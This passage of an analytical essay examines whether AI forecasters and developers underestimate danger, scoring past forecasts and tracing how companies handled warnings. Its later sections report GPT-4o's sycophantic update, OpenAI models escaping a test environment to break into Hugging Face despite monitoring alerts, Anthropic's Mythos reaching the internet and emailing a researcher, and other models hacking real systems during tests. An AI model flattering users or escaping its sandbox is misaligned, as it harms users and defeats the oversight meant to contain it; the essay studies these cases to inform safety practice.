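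Each engineer would then see two more findings, one alarming and one reassuring, in random order. The researchers would choose them from the records of many earlier models, so that the alarming finding was three times as common among models that failed the test as among those that passed, and the reverse was true of the reassuring one. An engineer who began with a 20% estimate of failure and saw the alarming finding first should go up to 43%, then return to 20% after the reassuring one. If the engineers who knew about the bonus tended to finish below where they started and the others didn't, the bonus would have biased their judgement. If both groups tended to finish below where they started, they would share a bias that the bonus didn't cause.

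The researchers could also offer everyone a free extra report on how the model might harm the public, and count how many people opened it. And they could give the same file to university researchers with similar skills. If the company engineers started with lower estimates but updated them just as fairly, the more likely explanation would be selection or different knowledge.

The experiment would need about 175 people in each of its two groups to have a good chance of detecting a modest difference between them (0.3 standard deviations). The frontier developers employ thousands, so there are enough engineers, but the companies would have to let them take part. A finding of no bias would be hard to interpret, because a bonus of a few hundred dollars is trivial compared with the shares that many of these engineers own. If even that small sum changed how they read the file, the shares would be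 a much more serious concern.

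## Whether past forecasts about AI erred towards too little danger

Some predictions about what AI would do by a given date can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. There is less evidence on forecasts of harm, and it shows errors in both directions. Developers have made very few numerical estimates of harm.

### Measuring a lean

Take a set of bad events to which somebody gave probabilities in advance. Average the probabilities and subtract the share of the events that happened:

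error = average stated probability − share that happened

A negative error means the forecaster expected too little harm. Suppose a company gives a 15% chance to each of 20 independent events, such as criminals using its model to steal more than $10 million within a year. It should expect three of them to happen. If seven (35%) happen, the error is 15 − 35 = −20 percentage points.

Bad luck can also produce a negative error. If 15% was the right figure for every event, the standard error of the share that happens is

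√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 8 percentage points

so an error of −20 is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. A company with sound estimates would see seven or more events only about 2% of the time.

That calculation assumes the events are independent, and AI harms often aren't. One unusually capable model could increase theft, fraud and blackmail together. If every pair of events had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be more than 17 points, and seven events would not be very surprising. Smaller forecasting errors are hard to detect even when events are independent. If a company says 10% when the right figure is 20%, a researcher needs about 85 independent events for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

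Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because extinction could happen only once, and survival is weak evidence about whether a forecast was right. In Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of 2026. Someone who said 5% would also expect the year to pass safely. A safe year is only about 1.05 times as likely on Cotra's figure as on theirs (99.5% against 95%), so it would take about 65 such years to favour Cotra's figure by 20 to 1.

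Fraud and hacking happen often enough that forecasts about them can be scored, but a company may predict fraud well and know nothing useful about superintelligence. Precautions also make the scores misleading, because a warning that leads engineers to fix a weakness later looks like a false alarm, as happened with the millennium bug.

### Progress came faster than most people expected

Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to check, since many test scores are public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

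| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

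Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Nearly everyone also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's AI agents produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

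These misses are closer to one surprise than to several, because anyone who misjudged the pace of AI progress got most of the questions wrong. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions. The review found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. The most aggressive recent forecasts overestimated the pace too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had described, a figure they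 later raised to about 75%. Cotra overestimated AI's performance on nearly every test in 2025 but greatly underestimated its revenue, predicting about $17 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

Company leaders' forecasts fit Suleyman's theory poorly. If leaders were avoiding thoughts of a drastically different future, they would probably predict slow progress, but they predicted more progress than anyone else. But high expectations for one's own product are also a common form of optimism, and they help sales. A founder could expect a powerful system too soon and still underestimate the damage it will do.

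### From capability to danger

A forecaster who underestimates what AI can do may underestimate the danger as a result. The reasoning is easiest to follow if the danger comes only from very powerful systems:

chance of disaster = chance that powerful AI arrives × chance of disaster if it does

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of powerful AI this century and a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone. Their estimate of extinction is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If fast progress convinces them that powerful AI is certain to arrive, their estimate rises to 1%. That is still well below the AI experts' 3%, because most of the disagreement between the two groups is about what a powerful system would do.

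Fast progress could change the other factor as well. It leaves less time for safety research, which would raise the chance of disaster, but it also gives defenders better tools for finding weak points in software. Systems that are more capable than expected also need not do more harm than expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, badly underestimated the systems, but so far they have been right that AI would have little effect on employment by now.

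### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and tried to change one another's minds, with little success on AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI stayed roughly ten times the superforecasters', though the medians given earlier, 3% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of eight.

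The tournament also included short-term questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
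| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their forecasts of AI progress were clearly more accurate. Subtracting 100% from these averages would not give a valid measure of error for the error formula, because even an ideal forecaster gives some probability to outcomes that don't happen.

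The experts may expect more of technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The median expert thought machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who was enthusiastic about technology would therefore have done well on AI but badly on carbon capture. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

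The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, including existential risk, were all close to zero. Forecasting records therefore don't support either the sceptics' view that extinction is unlikely or the worried experts' estimate of 3%, even though those experts forecast results on mathematics tests more accurately. The comparison is weak evidence, because the accuracy scores combine AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and someone could forecast AI very well but have a mediocre overall score.

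The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it plans to question for three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* finds that in nine months both the experts and the superforecasters had raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society by 2040. A later round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt directly with harm, with questions about a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people, a smaller disaster caused by AI, and losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime question is probably the most useful for judging bias, since forecasts can be checked against a new figure every year, while the catastrophe question will almost certainly provide no evidence until it is too late to use it.

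MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the Delphi study described earlier, whose forecasts of harm may also be hard to score. If none of its 18 most likely catastrophes has happened by the end of 2030, critics will call the experts alarmists. But the experts assumed that little would change, so they could reply that their warnings had helped.

### Two opposite mistakes about biology

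Biological weapons are the only danger for which experts' numerical forecasts can be compared with the results of a large experiment. The experts erred both towards too much danger and towards too little.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of leading virologists by April 2025.

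The experts had underestimated AI, so by their own estimates the danger was about five times what they had assumed. This is better evidence of underestimated danger than anything in Todd's list, because the experts had said in advance how the risk would depend on the capability. But this assumes they were right that a high test score makes an attack more likely.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind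 and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

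| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the specialists expected too much danger. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 virologists, but if the pattern holds more widely, it is evidence against the usual worry that experts play down the risks of their own field. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior researchers, also says the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters (METR, 2026).

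The trial is much weaker evidence that AI is safe than the headline figures suggest. So few people succeeded that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, their best estimate was that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people using a search engine. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

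Two in five participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, which a more practised user would surely have tried. The models are also now more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it on biology problems that people can do at a computer. The laboratory work seems to have been difficult partly because it required manual skill, and a better chatbot may not help much with that.

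Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That modest shift seems about right for one small trial with old models.

### A score for risk levels

One survey comes close to providing the data needed for the error formula. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed their answers. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several categories, and respondents forecast whether each rating would go up during 2025.

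| Category | Median probability of a higher rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 30% | Rose |
| Acting without human control | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The stated probabilities for the three categories with an outcome average about 52%, and all three ratings rose, so the error is −48 points. That error is large, but it rests on only three events. If the stated probabilities were right and the events independent, all three ratings would have risen about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65).

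Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, so they can hardly be averse to pessimism. Yet they gave only a 30% chance to the rise in the weapons category. According to Epoch AI, many didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. They also gave too much weight to the possibility that OpenAI would avoid reporting bad news about its own models.

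A higher rating is still a company's judgement of what its model could do, and doesn't measure actual harm. The respondents erred the other way on the one question about the public's reaction, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### What developers themselves predicted

Most of the forecasters so far don't run AI companies. The companies' leaders make many predictions, but usually about what their systems will do. When they talk about harm, they tend to leave out either the date or the probability. Suleyman's boardroom warnings were like this, so anyone could call them right or wrong at almost any time.

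Some developers have made more definite forecasts, and the best-known miss is by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2016, while working part-time at Google, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, reports that Hinton has since admitted the mistake. His forecast overstated the harm to jobs, but he saw it mainly as good news for patients, so it is equally an example of a developer expecting too much from the technology.

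OpenAI's first well-known warning about misuse also looks excessive now. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The worry was probably right about language models in general but several years too early, since GPT-2 was weak by today's standards.

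Dario Amodei's warning to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 is harder to judge. He said there was a substantial risk that, within two or three years, AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Two years later, a trial by Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. But the trial left out experienced people, who might gain more, and OpenAI has since raised its own rating for weapons risk. Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. There is little sign of this so far, but the forecast period runs until 2030.

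The forecasts in these cases tended to predict too much harm, but a list of public forecasts can include only the harms that developers thought of. If nobody at a company imagines an accident, nobody publishes a probability for it, and there is no forecast to mark wrong when it happens. For example, no developer seems to have published odds on its models breaking into another company during testing before OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. Suleyman's theory predicts such omissions, but they wouldn't appear as errors in a list of public forecasts. A company could, however, have made private estimates that were right.

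### Hindsight and striking cases

After something goes wrong, people tend to think that it was always likely and that they more or less knew it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes past forecasters look more careless than they were, because the one memo that warned of the accident now seems obviously important, while the many memos that warned of accidents that never happened have been forgotten.

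Choosing cases after the outcomes are known can also make an unbiased forecaster look biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 bad events. About 20 will happen. A critic of the industry could accurately list those 20 as disasters that experts thought unlikely, and a defender could accurately list the other 180 as false alarms.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how much the choice of forecasts matters. As of August 2026, it had marked four of its five settled predictions as missed, including Hinton's, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site says it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are usually the extreme ones, so it is unsurprising that most came too early. Todd looked at a broader set of forecasts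 from much the same period and concluded that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was.

The verdict can also depend on what counts as a miss. Amodei gets no credit in the ledger for predicting that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code at Anthropic. His forecast was wrong for someone deciding whether to hire a programmer in 2025, but it was much more useful than a forecast of 2054 for someone deciding how soon to prepare for AI that builds its own successors.

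## How AI companies have handled warnings and bad test results

Following a single warning through a company reveals more than the company's public forecasts, which don't show what staff knew before something went wrong. The relevant questions are what the warning was, who had it, what they decided and what happened next. In several publicly known cases, someone noticed the problem early and the work continued anyway.

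An organisation can discount a danger that its own members see, even if none of them is especially optimistic, because people tend to soften bad news when they report it to their superiors. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault, and four managers in turn pass the message on, each reporting two thirds of the figure they heard. The chief executive hears about 4%. Each manager understated the risk only somewhat, and may have done so only to avoid sounding alarmist.

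People also get used to small failures. When something the designers thought should never happen occurs a few times without doing harm, the staff start to treat it as part of the job. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster.

A deadline can also shift the burden of proof. Engineers have to show that a system is safe at the start of a project, but a week before launch, managers may instead ask worried engineers to show that it is dangerous. That is much harder when all they have is an odd reading or a bad feeling.

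### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

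The engineers didn't all agree with one another. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

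The outsider gave the highest figure, and the company that sold the engines was far more confident than NASA's engineers. Four estimates are too few to prove much, but their order is what we would expect if people's interests affected their judgement.

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose estimate of the risk of failure was more than 300 times lower than theirs. If each layer of management had halved the engineers' estimate, it would have taken about nine layers to produce that gap, so the managers must have got their figure some way other than gradual softening. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

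NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions before retiring the program in 2011, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more was less than one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39% by the engineers'. NASA redesigned the seals after Challenger, which presumably made later flights safer, so even the engineers may have slightly underestimated the risk in 1986.

Before the accident, all 24 flights had returned safely. That run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were right. The successes therefore favoured the managers' view by a factor of only about 1.3, but officials treated them as much stronger evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, officials claimed "a safety factor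 of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Similarly, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed even if the bridge is still standing.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that it had been up to the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe.

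Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' figure and didn't decide between them. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep the government's money coming, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

Feynman also found a part of NASA that handled bad news well. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The group had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because the software was so reliable, which Feynman thought would be a mistake. So people in the same agency, working to the same launch dates, could keep their standards when an independent group was responsible for finding faults.

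AI companies have a harder task than NASA in one respect. Everyone knew that an O-ring shouldn't erode, but AI developers often have no agreed specification of what counts as a failure in a model's behaviour.

### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

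Some of the experienced staff who try out each OpenAI model by hand before launch warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI decided not to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It finished the release on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. A few days later it said that launching had been "the wrong call".

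OpenAI weighed a hunch against numbers that measured the wrong thing. Asking users whether they like a model is a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

Suppose that one update in ten has a hidden fault of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is

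0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

If users are just as likely to approve of a flattering model as of a sound one, their approval shouldn't lower the 31% chance of a bad release. OpenAI would have had to weigh that risk against a short delay to a routine update.

These numbers are invented, and they also mean that 69% of the testers' worries would be false alarms. A company that held back every update somebody disliked would release very little. But the company could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering the testers.

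OpenAI may have discounted the warning more because of its launch rules than because of optimism. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered people using the model to do harm. They did not cover the model's personality, so a tester who disliked it had no recognised way to stop the release. OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception and personality block a launch even when the metrics look good.

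The episode also gives some support to Rohin Shah's expectation that developers will fix faults as they appear. OpenAI began reversing the release three days after finishing it. That was possible because users could see the fault and the company could restore the old version.

### Alarms before the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was models in use inside the company and the largest training runs. The monitoring left out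 some other runs in which models could use tools.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's own technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

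Whether the staff on call made a bad decision depends on what stopping would have cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimate that investigating the breach used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. Suppose stopping the evaluation for a day would have cost $50,000. Even if OpenAI cared only about avoiding a $4 million investigation, stopping was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 80 chance of preventing the breach. The staff may have thought the chance was lower, since most alerts are presumably false alarms. But competition is a poor explanation for the decision, because no rival would have overtaken OpenAI while it checked one test.

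Staff may have got used to models escaping during tests. Kahn and Forlini report that one of the models involved had also escaped from its environment in other tests, without reaching another company, and that Anthropic's Mythos had once got onto the internet during a safety test and emailed a researcher. Like an eroded O-ring, an escape that does no damage shows that the barrier doesn't work. OpenAI didn't say when its model's other escapes took place, so they may have come too late to serve as warnings. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

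After the breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, though other research and product work continued. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. By 28 August, the company was training a much more powerful model.

The most promising change is to the burden of proof. When the new monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff on call would no longer need to be sure of the danger before stopping. The monitoring is also more than a gesture, since it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

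OpenAI responded to the evidence only after an accident it couldn't keep private. A pause in June would have been much better evidence of caution.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause development and release if it couldn't do so in time. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

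By early 2026, Anthropic again had worrying test results. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and newer models came out before longer studies could finish. The people who had this ambiguous warning also ran the policy, and on 24 February they replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause.

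In the new version, many of the most demanding safeguards became industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic would follow only if others did. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic's reasons were that the danger levels had turned out to be too vague to convince anyone else, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

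Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher danger level would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to make the announcement. Severe consequences for a bad test result make a company more careful only if the people who interpret the test can resist the pressure to call the result good.

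NASA had dealt with that pressure by changing its definition of failure. Its engineers found cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's engines. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Anthropic also relaxed a rule as it approached the limit, but it did so openly and admitted that its own measures might not be enough to keep the risk low.

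Critics have mostly objected to the loss of a firm commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. But he approves of the company's honesty, and says officially breaking its promises is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

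Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. Many people had still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, because it only has to bring in outside reviewers in narrow circumstances.

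This case seems to fit the competitive explanation better than denial, since Anthropic's evaluators reported an awkward result and management described it in public. However, the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the situation the company fears, in which careless companies race past careful ones that have paused, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would have been as damaging as the company feared.

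That July version does contain a promise to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A company that hurries only because of its rivals should make such a promise. But rivals keep their best models secret, so clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find. Anthropic also amended the policy four times between February and July. Even if every amendment was sensible, outsiders can hardly rely on a promise in a policy that changes every few weeks.

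### Bad results that companies acted on

In April 2026, Anthropic's tests showed that its model Mythos could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software without human guidance. It found thousands of them, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and some of the attacks cost less than $50 to produce. Anthropic's managers had these results before the release and limited the model to selected partners. In June the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

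The bad news reached Anthropic's leadership and changed a decision that affected the company's income. But this news was easy to pass on because the result was dramatic, measurable and flattering to the company's engineers. A tester who thinks a model is a bit too friendly has a much harder case to make. The government evidently didn't think the later safeguards were enough, although it may have had reasons of its own.

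When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The warning in this case was the high score, which Moonshot's own developers had seen. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and couldn't withdraw copies once people had them, so it made sense to limit the model's hacking ability during training.

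The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth, and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. The precaution was modest, but Moonshot chose to publish a lower score than it could have had while competing with richer American companies.

OpenAI also acted on an inconclusive result in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It published this the day after reaching that conclusion and added monitoring wherever Astra could use tools. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution in this case, which was nearly the opposite of its decision about GPT-4o.

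Forlini writes that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level so it could work out further safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported that OpenAI released the model two days later. By then the company had spent almost four weeks on safeguards and may have done enough, but outsiders had very little time to check.

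### Grades for safety

Single cases can't show which companies are generally more careful. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure this twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades into scores from 0 to 4.3.

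| Company | Overall | Score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

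The institute is a campaigner, not a neutral examiner, and its panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both argued that the field neglects the dangers of AI. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, so a company whose managers honestly disagreed with the statement would lose marks.

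Companies also get credit on another indicator for answering the institute's questionnaire. Five companies answered it, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their grades. The institute keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential, so readers can't see how closely the seven reviewers agreed.

The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their grades, since a strict panel would mark everyone down. All nine companies face competition, yet Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, so managers must have some freedom to be more or less careful.

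An index like this measures documents and procedures better than it measures what people do in practice. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests, yet its models broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the institute stopped gathering evidence. The reviewers did, however, also advise OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely.

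They also asked who has the power to stop a release. They want OpenAI's leaders to lose the right to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent. NASA's software testers were useful partly because a failed test caused alarm. An AI company with equally good testers may gain little from them if a manager trying to meet a launch date can ignore their results.

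### Whether staff can speak

If a company doesn't act on an employee's warning, the employee can take it elsewhere. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and OpenAI dropped them. Because of these terms, former employees' silence before then was not a reliable sign that they were content.

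In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect staff who go public after other routes have failed.

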